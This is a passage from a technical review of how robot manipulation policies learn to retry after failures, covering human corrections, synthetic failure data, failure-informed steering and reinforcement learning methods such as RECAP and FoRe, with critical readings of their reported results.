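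*AutoIntervene* (2026) found a similar result with human operators. Over seven tasks, two rounds of targeted interventions improved the average success rate more than additional full demonstrations did. *EgoRecovery* (2026) kept a fixed set of 50 successful and 50 recovery recordings from the robot, and added recordings of people doing the tasks themselves. When the number of ordinary human successes increased from 200 to 800, the robot's success rate from the initial state rose from 55.0% to 73.8%. But at every matched amount of human data, the robot recovered more often when trained on recordings of recoveries than on recordings of ordinary successes. So a test that counts only final successes from a clean start may undervalue corrections.

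The advantage of training on corrections may shrink as a policy trains for longer. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a later edition of the competition that Larchenko and colleagues won. For a task of setting up a coffee station, the team fine-tuned one version of the policy on the 200 demonstrations and another with 5% of its training samples drawn from 70 segments in which an operator recovered from a failure. Human corrections improved single tasks at small scale, but as the main training run went on, the base policy closed most of the gap without them. The team suspects that corrections mainly help undertrained models. This is plausible for mistakes that longer training removes, but it applies less clearly to mistakes that remain.

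None of these comparisons raises the share of corrections step by step while keeping the total amount of data fixed, so they give little basis for choosing between the 5% in the coffee task and the 39.9% that *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) uses for expert recoveries in its training mixture. RaC's ablation changes the balance between going back and pushing forward within the interventions, so it doesn't test the overall share of corrections.

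### Learning the mistake along with the correction

A recording of a correction often begins with a mistake, and behaviour cloning trains the policy to imitate the mistake along with the correction. Suppose the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of the cup, and then a person takes over and grasps it properly. A policy trained on the whole recording learns to grasp the cup properly after a miss, but it also learns to miss on its first attempt, so it could end up making more mistakes.

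*RePO-VLA* (2026) provides direct evidence that adding raw recordings of failures and recoveries to the training data can make a policy worse. A policy trained only on successes folded a towel in 40% of standard trials, but adding the raw recordings lowered the rate to 0%. Cutting the recordings into segments and adding resets only brought it back to 40%. The reported rates are all multiples of ten, so there may have been few trials, but a fall from 40% to 0% is hard to dismiss.

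The simplest way to keep a policy from learning the mistake along with the correction is to cut the mistake from the training data. HG-DAgger and RaC train only on the human part of an intervention. *LIBERO-RECOVER* restores the simulation to a failure state and has people recover from there, so its recovery recordings never contain the mistake. But a policy with memory can learn from the failed attempt what to change, and cutting the attempt removes that information. Torne and colleagues therefore keep the attempt in the policy's input while training it on the correction.

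Labelling keeps the failed part of a recording but marks it as worse. On a larger set of towel recordings, *RePO-VLA*'s policy succeeded in 20% of trials without labels and in 70% with values that mark how promising each moment is. Both versions started from the same network and used the same data and training budget. Such labels can be made without a person. *PerturBot* (2026), for example, gives a failed segment an instruction that describes what the robot actually did. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) used an earlier version of this idea, which weights recorded actions in training according to where people intervened.

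Discarding everything before the takeover can also waste useful data. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, point out that an operator who watches without intervening implicitly approves of what the robot is doing, and they train on that signal too. They report that a policy can learn this way from a handful of interventions.

Even when recordings are cut perfectly, a policy trained on many examples of a gripper backing away from an object may back away when nothing has gone wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having people intervene earlier. The operator wears a headset that shows the policy's next 1.5 seconds of motion in the room, so they can take over before an expected error. During the takeover, the system records what the policy would have done and trains the policy to prefer the operator's movements.

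With five correction episodes per condition, this raised the average success rate of X-VLA, a pre-trained VLA policy, to 76.9%, compared with 57.8% for HG-DAgger. For a diffusion policy, which also generates movements from noise, the rates were 70.3% and 44.0%. The comparison changes both the timing of the corrections and the training objective, so it doesn't show that timing alone caused the improvement. Jiang and colleagues separately found that policies trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements in successful episodes as policies trained on late corrections.

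Early takeovers may make retrying harder to learn, because recordings in which the operator always prevents the miss contain little guidance on what to do after one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that recoveries recorded after an error can be valuable when a robot has to try again. A policy could therefore need corrections from both before and after a miss. A test with deliberately caused misses would show what a policy loses when it trains only on corrections made before a miss.

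### Operators, costs and other tasks

Operators have to recognise trouble in time, take over smoothly and know when to hand back control. Hu and colleagues found that without instructions, operators rarely produced a good balance of recoveries and corrections. To show operators which positions were familiar from the demonstrations, they displayed a heat map of where the grippers had been. The handheld controllers measured movement relative to their pose at takeover, so operators did not have to match their hands to the robot's pose first.

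Returning control at the right moment is also difficult. *AutoIntervene* notes that with a manual switch, a recording can continue past the recovery into states the policy already handles. Its system therefore returns control to the policy automatically once the robot's state and the policy's proposed action resemble the demonstrations again. Some tasks may not allow a takeover at all. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) uses corrections for four tasks but not for turning a marker inside a robot hand, where a takeover isn't possible.

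The hours of recorded data understate the human time that corrections take, because someone has to watch the robot until it goes wrong. In RaC, runs that succeed without help go into the training data but don't count towards the human data budget, even though a person still has to be ready to intervene. As the policy improves, people have to watch for longer to collect each new correction, but the robot should need less help later. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system that rewinds the robot needed more human intervention at first. After two rounds of fine-tuning, its intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the earlier system from *Robot Learning on the Job*.

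People can also record recoveries without a robot, which is much cheaper. *EgoRecovery* measured a conversion rate of ten human recoveries to one robot recovery. With a budget worth 80 robot recoveries, replacing a moderate share of them with human ones at this rate gave better recovery than robot data alone. The experiments kept some robot recoveries in the mixture, so the result doesn't remove the need for robot recordings.

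For a generalist policy, the most important question is how well corrections transfer between tasks. Returning the arm to an earlier position might be a fairly general skill, since it covers both pulling a hanger out of a collar and lifting a lid off its container. The correction that follows depends more on the objects. RaC doesn't measure transfer, because Hu and colleagues collected interventions for each task and tested the policies on that same task. They leave applying RaC to VLA policies for future work. The BEHAVIOR team lacked the time and computing power to extend its recovery data to all 100 tasks, so its gains on single tasks don't show transfer either.

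*OopsieRecover* (2026) tries to make one correction useful in other situations by inferring why the person intervened. A vision-language model receives the scene, the robot's movements before the takeover, what the person did next and a written comment. The model proposes explanations, and the system picks one that fits and turns it into a rule for steering the policy. The rule applies only where the same reason seems to hold, so the correction doesn't alter the robot's behaviour everywhere. This avoids retraining the policy, but the correction will carry over properly only if the inferred reason is right.

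## Experiments that train on manufactured failures and failed recordings

Experimenters can deliberately make a robot fail and have a program work out the correction. They can also train on recordings of failed runs that nobody corrected. Both approaches save human time and let experimenters control which failures enter the training data, so they can test whether those failures caused an improvement.

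### Throwing the arm off course

In demonstrations, the arm's posture is tied to the progress of the task, so a policy seldom learns what to do when the arm is in an odd place. Zhao and colleagues manufacture such situations from ten human demonstrations per task:

1. An existing program called MimicGen cuts the demonstrations into segments, such as grasping a mug and placing it. It fits the segments to new object positions and joins them into new runs, 500 in all.
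2. At the start of each run and between segments, the arm makes a random movement of up to half a metre and 45 degrees.
3. A bridging movement takes the arm from wherever it has ended up to the starting pose of the next segment.
4. The policy trains on the bridge and the segments that follow, as well as on the original segments. The random movement stays out of the training data, so the policy doesn't learn to make it.

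The new training sequence is (dᴮ, a₁, a₂, …), where dᴮ is the bridge and a₁, a₂, … are the segments that follow. It leaves out the random movement, dᴬ. In the cup example, the recording could start with the arm up near the shelf and the cup still on the table, then show the arm going down to the cup. A policy that learns from many such recordings can't rely on the arm's height to tell whether it has the cup.

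The bridge simply interpolates between two poses and ignores obstacles, so a few generated runs are invalid. Zhao and colleagues accept this to get a large and varied dataset. In a coffee-making task, larger disturbances improved the policy up to a point and then made it worse, possibly because 500 runs were too few to cover the wider range of poses.

However, the disturbance as they describe it moves the arm but doesn't close the gripper. A real miss leaves the gripper shut, and Larchenko and colleagues' policies got stuck in that state. The generated data may therefore prepare a policy better for the arm's position after a miss than for the closed gripper.

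### Retry or reset

Disturbing the arm prepares the policy only for failures that leave the objects in a state that could occur in a successful run. Zhao and colleagues train separate reset skills for other failures, such as a toppled cup.

To find out which resets a task needs, Zhao and colleagues ran the policy for hundreds of episodes and used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to analyze videos of the failures. They instructed the model to identify when each failure happened and which object the robot must handle first to reset the scene. If a coffee pod is jammed under the coffee machine's lid, for example, the robot has to open the lid before it can free the pod. A person then recorded 20 demonstrations of each reset, and the disturbance method expanded these to 500. The reset data therefore needs human corrections, unlike the retry data. When the robot is in use, the vision-language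 model also monitors the scene and switches the policy to a separate set of weights for the reset.

In nine simulated tasks with 50 trials each, the complete system succeeded in 84.0% of trials, compared with 72.2% for π0.5, the policy it builds on. Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts separately on coffee making and a three-piece assembly, each with a narrow and a wide range of starting positions. The averages over these four settings are:

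| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60.5% |
| Resets only | 65.5% |
| Retry training only | 70.0% |
| Retry training and resets | 73.5% |
| Both, with a person choosing the resets | 80.5% |

Most of the gain came from the retry training. Adding resets raised the success rate by another 3.5 percentage points, or seven more successes in 200 trials, which could easily be chance. The robot reset the lid of the coffee machine in 84% of attempts but the pod in only 24%, because it often had to grasp a toppled pod, turn it and stand it upright.

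These figures measure completed tasks, not retries. Some of the gain may come from better first attempts, because a policy that can begin a grasp from many arm poses may also grasp better the first time. Zhao and colleagues found that the gains were mostly larger when the objects' starting positions varied more, which fits either explanation. Their experiment is good evidence that the disturbed recordings help, but only indirect evidence that the robot retries more often.

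### Which failures to manufacture

A policy's own mistakes are usually less random than these disturbances. For example, it may tend to close the gripper too far to the left. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) introduces more specific errors into successful demonstrations, such as closing the gripper late or weakly, or shifting the hand sideways. Because the program makes these changes itself, it can calculate the correction as a direction and a number of steps.

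*FailSafe* (2025) points out that reversing the error could drive the gripper into the object. Its program therefore compares the failed run with a correct one, finds a movement from the bad pose to a suitable pose on the correct path, and checks that this movement works before adding it to the data.

In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) base their manufactured failures on ones the policy has made. They run the policy 100 times on a task. When a grasp fails, they measure where the gripper was relative to the object as it closed, and when a placement fails, they measure where the object was relative to its target as the gripper opened. Each failure gives three distances and a rotation. They fit a probability distribution to each of these four measurements, separately for each step of the task, and draw new errors from the distributions. The simulator applies the error and continues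 simulating the physics, so the object may slide or tip over. A motion planner then produces the correction, which ends once the robot completes that step.

If the policy usually closes the gripper two centimetres to the left of the cup, most of the manufactured misses will also be about two centimetres to the left. But fitting each measurement separately loses any connection between them. If the gripper closes too high only when it is also too far left, the manufactured misses won't reproduce that pattern.

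Xiao and colleagues compared these failures with random errors drawn evenly from the same range, using equal numbers of corrections and identical training. Averaged over five simulated tasks, π0 succeeded in 56.6% of runs when trained on failures based on experience and 44.4% when trained on random ones. For π0-FAST, a variant that generates movements as a sequence of discrete symbols, the rates were 24.6% and 15.8%. The benefit varied widely by task. π0's success rate at lifting a pot rose from 66% to 91%, while π0-FAST's rate at handing over a block stayed at 16%.

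This is strong evidence that the choice of failures matters, because nothing else changed. It doesn't show whether Zhao and colleagues should have used fewer random disturbances, since theirs cover a much wider range and are meant to separate posture from progress, not to imitate misses. Collecting the experience also takes fairly few runs. In a test on three tasks, increasing the preliminary runs from 50 to 100 raised average success from 45.0% to 51.5%, and increasing them to 150 brought no further gain.

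### Corrections and a separate monitor

In Xiao and colleagues' system, a monitor outside the policy triggers retries. The language model GPT-4.1 first divides the task into steps. After the gripper closes or opens, the monitor estimates the positions of the gripper, object and target from camera images. If the grasp has failed, the monitor instructs the policy to grasp again, up to a set number of times. Peng and colleagues also use an outside controller, which hands over to a separate retry policy trained by reinforcement learning on staged misses.

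The effects of the monitor and the corrections can be separated, because Xiao and colleagues tested each alone on five simulated tasks:

| Version | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.6% | 11.8% |
| Monitor only | 35.8% | 13.8% |
| Corrections only | 40.8% | 20.8% |
| Both | 54.8% | 31.6% |

The versions without corrections trained on an equal number of additional ordinary recordings instead, so the gain of about nine points from corrections alone isn't due to more data. For π0, the gains from each part alone total 13.4 points, but the two parts together add 23.2. One likely reason is that a policy benefits little from an instruction to grasp again if it hasn't practised doing so, or from the practice if it doesn't notice the miss.

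Returning the robot to an earlier point without a learned correction helped less than the complete method. On three tasks, π0 alone succeeded in 39.7% of runs. It succeeded in 45.7% when the same monitor returned it to the end of the previous step after an error, and the complete method succeeded in 64.0%.

Xiao and colleagues also built FSR-Bench, a benchmark in which every run begins just after a failure. It has 36 failure scenarios across five two-armed tasks. The 21 easy scenarios, such as a missed grasp or an object placed slightly off target, usually need one correction. The 15 hard ones, such as a tipped object or an occupied target location, need several steps or both arms. A run counts as a recovery if the robot reaches the goal set for that scenario within a time limit.

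All the policies in this benchmark trained on evenly distributed random errors, while the test failures followed the distribution of errors in real runs of several policies. The training and test errors belong to the same kinds of scenario. Over 100 trials per task and difficulty level, adding the monitor raised π0's average recovery rate from 38.8% to 57.2% on easy scenarios and from 15.8% to 21.2% on hard ones. More than half of the easy gain came from pot lifting, where the rate rose from 30% to 78%. Both versions had trained on the same corrections, so the benchmark measures the benefit of the monitor, not of learning from experienced failures.

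The low recovery rates on hard scenarios are a reason to be cautious about the other results. The best policy failed to recover in almost four out of five hard cases, even with corrections in its training data and a monitor to prompt it.

### Scoring failed recordings

A failed recording may still contain useful movements. The arm might approach the cup correctly and go wrong only as the gripper closes. *RePO-VLA* tries to keep the useful part by giving every recorded moment a value between 0 and 1. Successful runs and successful corrections get 1, and the movements that led to a later corrected error get 0. For a run that ended in failure, the value at time t is

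v = V · (1 − t/T)³

T is the length of the run, and V measures how closely the run resembles successful ones. A network calculates V by turning videos into lists of numbers and comparing them. It learns from successful runs, in which its score should rise steadily from start to finish. If V is 0.8, a moment a quarter of the way through the failed run gets 0.34, and a moment halfway through gets 0.10.

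This formula assumes that failed runs begin well and get worse, rather than locating the mistake. The assumption is reasonable for a late miss but wrong if the arm knocks the cup over in its first movement. The choice of exponent also affected results in towel folding on a real robot, where an exponent of 3 gave 70% success, while 1 and 10 both gave 40%.

During training, the policy receives the value as an extra input. When the robot is in use, this input is always set to 1 to request movements like those marked as good in the recordings. The policy needs no failure detector. The recordings contain both poor movements and corrections from situations similar to the one after a miss, and an input of 1 should make the policy favour the corrections.

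One experiment tests this idea directly. A towel-folding policy succeeded in 22 of 30 trials with a high value as input and in 14 of 30 with zero, the value meant to produce bad movements. Both sets of trials used the same network, so better training can't explain the difference, although with so few trials chance still might. The value also only partly influences the policy, which still folded the towel nearly half the time with zero as input.

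### Steering away from failure

*Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) uses failed recordings in a method called Adaptive Failure-Informed Learning (AFIL), which adds a second action generator to π0.5. Both generators share the part of the network that processes images and instructions, but one learns only from successful movements and corrections, and the other only from failures. The failures come from running the policy itself, so nobody has to decide in advance what kinds to include.

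Like π0, π0.5 turns noise into an action chunk in small steps. At each step, the success generator returns a direction vₛ and the failure generator returns a direction v_f. The robot's chunk then moves in the direction

v = vₛ − λ · v_f, with λ = α(1 − cos(vₛ, v_f))

The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree, so λ is zero and there is no steering. The cosine is 0 when they are at right angles, so λ equals α, which Zheng and colleagues set to 1. λ varies because successful and failed runs often begin alike. Both start by reaching for the cup, so steering away from failure at that point would also steer the arm away from the cup.

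Zheng and colleagues tested five tasks in the ManiSkill simulator, with 150 runs per task. π0.5 trained only on successes had an average success rate of 56%. Adding 1,000 failed runs that a motion planner had corrected raised this to 70%, and steering with 1,500 uncorrected failures raised it to 80%. Half of those failures gave much of the benefit. On LIBERO, where there was little room for improvement, the average was 98.4%, compared with a published 96.9% for π0.5.

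The corrections also helped when the amount of data stayed fixed. On three of these tasks, Zheng and colleagues compared 1,500 successes with a mixture of 750 successes and 750 corrections. The mixture raised success by about 3 points in cube stacking, 7 in a longer placing task and 22 in pulling a cube to a target. With steering but no corrected runs, success at placing a bowl and a spoon rose from 38.6% to 50.7%. Their other steering example, lifting a peg, is harder to interpret because its baseline figures match those given elsewhere for stacking cubes.

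They also tried a single generator that learned from all the recordings, with the word "success" or "failure" added to the instruction. It averaged 66% on the five tasks, compared with 80% for two generators. This suggests that labelling whole runs in words isn't enough, but it doesn't test the method in *RePO-VLA*, which uses one generator with a numerical value for each moment.

Neither method gives the policy a record of what has failed in the current episode. The failure generator can make a habitual mistake less likely from the first attempt onwards. In Liu and colleagues' proof, this corresponds to raising ρ, the chance that the first strategy is right. But if a grasp fails for a reason the cameras can't show, the policy receives the same steering on the next attempt and may well repeat the grasp.

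### When the test resembles the training data

The simulated test in *RePO-VLA* closely resembles its training data. Its program makes some training failures by forcing the gripper open for 30 time steps as the robot lifts an object. In the test, the program holds the gripper open for 30 frames as the robot begins to grasp. Over ten tasks, π0.5 trained only on successes completed 15.0% of disturbed runs in tidy scenes and 15.4% in randomised ones, while the full method completed 37.0% and 43.0%. *RePO-VLA* reports 50 runs per task, but all twenty per-task percentages for the full method are multiples of ten, which would be more typical of ten runs.

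Two of the ten tasks, opening a laptop and pressing a stapler, are weak tests of recovery because π0.5 did about as well with the disturbance as without it. On the other eight, π0.5 averaged about 4%, while the full method averaged 25% in tidy scenes and about 33% in randomised ones. Recovery data clearly helped here, at least for a disturbance that the training data covered. *RePO-VLA* makes no claim about unfamiliar kinds of failure and lists severe occlusion and misused tools among the cases it leaves out.

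Both Zhao et al. and Zheng et al. let failures arise naturally in most of their tests. This better tests whether manufactured data prepares a policy for its own mistakes, but they report only how many runs ended in success. Zheng et al. also tested unfamiliar objects and cluttered tables, with 75 runs on each of three tasks. Success averaged 14% after training on successes, 50% with corrected failures, and 58% with steering as well. The benefit of corrections therefore isn't limited to the objects in the recordings, though part of it may come from more varied situations in the data rather than from retrying.

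### Results on real robots

All four methods have also run on real robots, with very different numbers of trials:

| Source | Test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Stacking three blocks, 40 trials | π0.5: 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Inserting a U-shaped block, 40 trials | π0.5: 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Four two-armed tasks, 100 trials each | π0: 30.8% | 50.0% |
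| *RePO-VLA* | Four two-armed tasks with disturbances, 10 trials each | π0.5: 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Picking up a cube, 50 trials | Same network without steering: 50% | 92% |

Xiao and colleagues have the most convincing results, with 400 trials for each policy. They also rebuilt the *FailSafe* method on the same robot, and it reached 36.3% with π0. In simulation, a planner supplied the corrections. No planner could do this for the real robot, so people steered it to provide 20 corrections for each type of error, and the experiment automates only the choice of which failures to correct.

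*RePO-VLA* also relies on human recoveries for its real tasks, 50 per task. Its best-known result, a rise from 4 to 15 successes in 20 trials under disturbance (20% to 75%), comes from two tasks with ten trials each and four times as much recovery data. With the original amount of data, the full method did worse (30.0%) than its first stage (37.5%), which trains only on successes and on corrections cut out of their recordings. The value labels apparently need a larger collection of failures. With the larger collection, the labels raised towel folding from two successes in ten to seven when a person disturbed the robot, the same gain as without disturbance. The operator in these trials at least didn't know which policy was running.

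The disturbance method comes closest to making retry data without a person, since it generated 50 demonstrations of each real task from ten. But the two gains were five and four extra successes in 40 trials, so they are weak evidence on their own.

The large gain in picking up a cube is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 21 extra successes, 16 came from two of the five starting positions, where the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 trials without steering and 18 of 20 with it. A robot that nearly always fails from certain positions probably has a consistent fault in its grasp. Steering may have corrected that fault on the first attempt, and the whole improvement could then have come without any retries.

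## Experiments with reinforcement learning

Human corrections, motion planners and labels on failed recordings all provide information about which movements would have been better. Reinforcement learning can instead rely on a reward for the outcome, so a policy can learn to retry even if no recording contains a retry.

### Why a reward for finishing can produce a retry

Suppose that the gripper has just missed the cup. Each second costs the robot one point, and failing the task costs 100. A grasp takes ten seconds and succeeds half the time, and the example ignores the time needed to carry the cup to the shelf. The return is the sum of all rewards and costs from this moment on, and it depends on what the robot does next:

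- Carrying on to the shelf with an empty gripper takes 15 seconds and fails, for a return of −115.
- Stopping immediately also fails, for a return of −100.
- Grasping once more, and stopping if that fails, has an expected return of −10 − 0.5 × 100 = −60.

The retry has the highest expected return, although the reward doesn't mention retries.

But the robot must sometimes retry before training can favour retrying, since otherwise there is no good outcome to learn from. Suppose that a cloned policy goes back for the cup after 5% of its misses and carries on after the other 95%. Its average return after a miss is 0.05 × (−60) + 0.95 × (−115), or about −112. Going back is about 52 points better than this average, and carrying on is about 3 points worse. These differences are called advantages, and training uses them to make going back more likely.

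The time penalty also determines when the policy should stop retrying. Let c be the penalty for one attempt, p the attempt's chance of success and C the penalty for failing the task. Another attempt is better than stopping if pC > c, which means p > c/C. In the example, a retry is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.1.

If p is the same for every attempt, this comparison never changes, so the robot should either keep trying or not start. A stopping point appears when each failure makes the next success less likely. In the earlier example with two kinds of scene, the chance of success fell from 30% for the first attempt to 17%, 8% and 4% for the next three. The number of worthwhile attempts then depends on the cost of time:

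| Cost per second | Cost of one attempt | Chance of success needed | Attempts worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5% | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 20% | 1 |

A policy without memory can't follow such a rule if the second attempt looks the same to it as the fifth. The rule also assumes that the robot can end the episode early. If every episode runs until success or a time limit, the robot receives the same penalty per second for standing still as for grasping, so even a tiny chance of success justifies another attempt. The risk of breaking the cup would be a reason to stop sooner.

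The same reward also favours grasping the cup on the first try, since the policy loses 10 points if its first grasp works and 20 if it misses and then succeeds on a retry. So, as with RaC, a higher success rate alone isn't evidence of more retrying.

### Regrasping in 2018

Learned regrasping is older than VLA policies. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan et al., 2018) used more than 580,000 real grasp attempts to train a network to choose a robot's movements. The robot kept updating its grasp from new camera images instead of committing to one grasp point at the start. It succeeded in 96% of its grasps on unfamiliar objects.

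Kalashnikov and colleagues report that their QT-Opt policy learned on its own to regrasp objects, probe them for a good grip and move them into a better position. Google's *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) includes a recording of the robot trying several grasps before it picks up a difficult object. QT-Opt's 96% grasp success rate doesn't show how many objects needed a second grasp. QT-Opt also learned only a single skill, so its results don't establish whether a policy for long, varied tasks would learn to retry in the same way.

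### How RECAP works

RECAP applies reinforcement learning to a large VLA policy. Physical Intelligence used it to train π∗0.6, which is based on π0.6, a successor of π0.5. The name stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, in *π∗0.6*, describe the method, which has six parts:

1. **Reward.** A person marks each episode as a success or a failure. Every time step costs one point. A successful episode ends with a reward of 0, and a failed one ends with a large penalty.
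2. **Value function.** A second, smaller network learns to predict the return from the current observation and instruction. In a run that is going to succeed, the correct prediction is minus the number of steps remaining. The developers scale the predictions to lie between −1 and 0, because tasks differ in length.
3. **Advantage.** For each movement, the system adds the rewards over the next N steps to the value predicted after those steps, then subtracts the value predicted at the start.
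4. **Conditioning.** If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" as an extra input during training. Otherwise it receives "Advantage: negative". In use, the input is always "positive".
5. **Corrections.** When a person takes over, the system labels all of that person's movements as positive, whatever the value function predicts.
6. **Deployment and retraining.** The robot performs the task, sometimes with a person ready to take over. The developers add the new episodes to the data, retrain the value function and the policy, and repeat.

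The advantage in the third part is

A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

where r is the reward at each step, o is the observation, V is the predicted value, and the subscript n is the number of steps N. Suppose that as the hand nears the cup, the value function predicts 60 more steps. The gripper misses, and ten steps later the prediction is 70. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 60 = −20, so the miss gets a negative label. The robot then goes back, and over the next ten steps the prediction falls from 70 to 50. The advantage is −10 − 50 + 70 = +10, so going back gets a positive label.

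One episode can therefore contain both kinds of label, which addresses the problem of learning the mistake along with the correction. *RePO-VLA* also gives its policy a value as an input, but it sets that value with a fixed formula for failed runs. RECAP's value function can show where a run went wrong. Amin and colleagues give the example of a laundry run in which one arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt. The predicted value falls at the mistake, and the robot then refolds the shirt.

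A robot's mistake may come well before the visible failure. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π∗0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter, the handled filter basket of an espresso machine, possibly because it picked the portafilter up at a bad angle. Repeating the insertion wouldn't fix the grip. If the value function links the failure to the original grasp, training can favour better grasps.

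Before the loop starts, Amin and colleagues pre-train the value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the chosen task, all labelled positive. They restart each later round from the pre-trained networks to help avoid gradual drift. The value function isn't used when the robot performs the task, so the policy itself has to respond to a miss. In Xiao and colleagues' system, a separate monitor detects the miss and triggers a retry.

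### What the results for π∗0.6 measure

Amin and colleagues tested a two-armed robot on espresso making, box assembly and laundry folding. Their baseline was the policy after pre-training with advantage labels and fine-tuning on demonstrations. Adding data from the robot's own runs more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry.

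The announcement claims that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. If the rate had more than doubled to over 90%, the baseline would have failed more than half the time, and failures would have fallen by a factor of at least five, rather than the factor of about two that the paper reports.

Three experiments followed the policy over two rounds of training:

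| Task | New data per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 autonomous runs | Success above 90% after the first round; throughput up 50% after both |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | 600 autonomous runs | 97% success |
| Box assembly | 600 autonomous runs and 360 with interventions | Throughput fell, then doubled in the second round; about 90% success at folding and labelling |

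The first two experiments are good evidence that autonomous practice can improve a policy without new human corrections, though people still had to mark the outcomes and reset the scene. How much corrections help is less clear. Amin and colleagues got a worse policy when they removed the autonomous runs from the training data for T-shirts and shorts, but they report no version trained without corrections for espresso, varied laundry or boxes. They say that whether corrections or practice helps more depends on the task, and that using both generally works best.

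The T-shirt comparison is also hard to interpret. Amin and colleagues describe the full training data for this task as including corrections, but elsewhere they say that both rounds of improvement used only autonomous runs. If the second description is complete, the version without autonomous runs had only demonstrations, and the comparison can't show whether corrections help. That version also had less training data overall.

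Another experiment compared RECAP with two other ways of learning from the same T-shirt data. One was a version of PPO, a common method that changes the policy's action probabilities in small steps. The other gave more weight to recorded actions with a high advantage. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP, and the second produced slow policies with a reasonable success rate. This supports RECAP's use of labels, but both alternatives used data collected while running RECAP. That made the setting difficult for PPO, which normally learns from runs by its own latest policy.

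None of these experiments counts retries. Amin and colleagues report success rates and throughput, but throughput can rise even if a policy retries just as often. Suppose that folding a shirt takes 60 seconds without mistakes, and each miss and retry adds 30 seconds. A policy that averages two misses per shirt folds 30 shirts an hour. It would fold 60 an hour if it stopped missing, but also if it missed just as often and did everything twice as fast.

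The collar experiment has the same ambiguity. Each run started with the shirt in a position from which the baseline often folded it wrongly. RECAP removed most of these errors, but the robot may have learned to fold correctly the first time instead of noticing a bad fold and redoing it. Physical Intelligence reports that boxes sometimes need refolding after a mistake and that the robot puts back extra sheets when several stick together. These examples show that the policy can recover, but not how often it did so before and after RECAP.

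A direct test would cause the same misses before and after training, then count how often the robot retries and how often the retry succeeds. Comparing policies trained with corrections only, practice only and both would be particularly useful. RaC trains policies on human demonstrations of retries, so a policy that learned to retry from practice alone would be better evidence that the reward had produced the behavior.

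### Training the retry itself

Peng and colleagues train the retry directly in their method, FoRe. They use a force sensor to split each demonstration into an approach phase that ends with a grasp and a transport phase that ends with placement. They train a separate policy for each phase. A third policy, for retries, starts as a copy of the approach policy.

In each staged miss, the simulated arm starts in a pose from early in the transport phase, and the object stays where it was before the grasp. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if the force stays steady during the lift, and 0 if the force drops towards zero. Its advantage is its reward minus the average for the group of attempts from the same state:

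Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the movements in the two successful attempts more likely, with an advantage of 0.75, and those in the other six less likely, with an advantage of −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and training doesn't change the policy. Because the attempts have to differ, Peng and colleagues add noise during training to the movements of VLA-Adapter, which is otherwise deterministic.

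During deployment, a controller switches to the retry policy if the robot is in the transport phase, the gripper has been commanded to hold, and the measured force is near zero. It switches back to the transport policy when the force returns. The controller checks for the hold command because force also disappears when the robot deliberately releases an object. Without this check, average success in a simulated test with a suction gripper fell from 87.6% to 80.1%.

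That test consists of 22 tasks with 50 runs each. For VLA-Adapter, Peng and colleagues report the effect of each part:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 69.2% |
| Separate approach and transport policies, no triggered retries | 76.2% |
| Retries with the approach policy | 82.4% |
| Retries with the policy trained by reinforcement learning | 87.6% |

Allowing a retry added 6.2 percentage points, even though the approach policy had learned only from successful demonstrations. Reinforcement learning added another 5.2 points, less than a third of the total gain. Much of the problem was therefore that the original policy carried on after a miss. When a controller stopped it, the ordinary grasping skills it had already learned were often enough for a retry.

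Some of the first gain of 7.0 points may also come from retries. The approach policy stays in control until the gripper makes contact, so if the gripper closes on air, the policy can reach for the object again without the controller detecting a failure. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps less if the policy never touches the object. In the cup example, if the gripper closed completely beside the cup, the transport phase would never begin, so the controller wouldn't call the retry policy.

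The full method also raised π0.5's success rate on the suction tasks from 85.9% to 92.4%. On a real robot with a suction gripper and 40 trials per task, VLA-Adapter's average success rate rose by 25.0 percentage points to 51.7%, and π0.5's rose by 21.7 points to 70.0%. The real-robot results don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the controller and the split into two policies, so they don't show that the trained retry caused the improvements.

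The results on the original LIBERO tasks are weaker evidence. FoRe raised π0.5 from 92.1% to 98.3%, but Zheng and colleagues cite a published average of 96.9% for π0.5 alone. Against that baseline, the gain would be 1.4 points.

### Counting successes after the first attempt

*Dr. Grasp-RL* (Xu, Sun and Zou, 2026) measures retries much more directly. It uses reinforcement learning to train a robot arm with a five-fingered hand to pick up objects. The policy receives the object's position and shape rather than instructions and camera images, so it isn't a VLA policy. The results therefore show what reinforcement learning can do for grasping, but not whether a generalist policy would learn the same behaviour.

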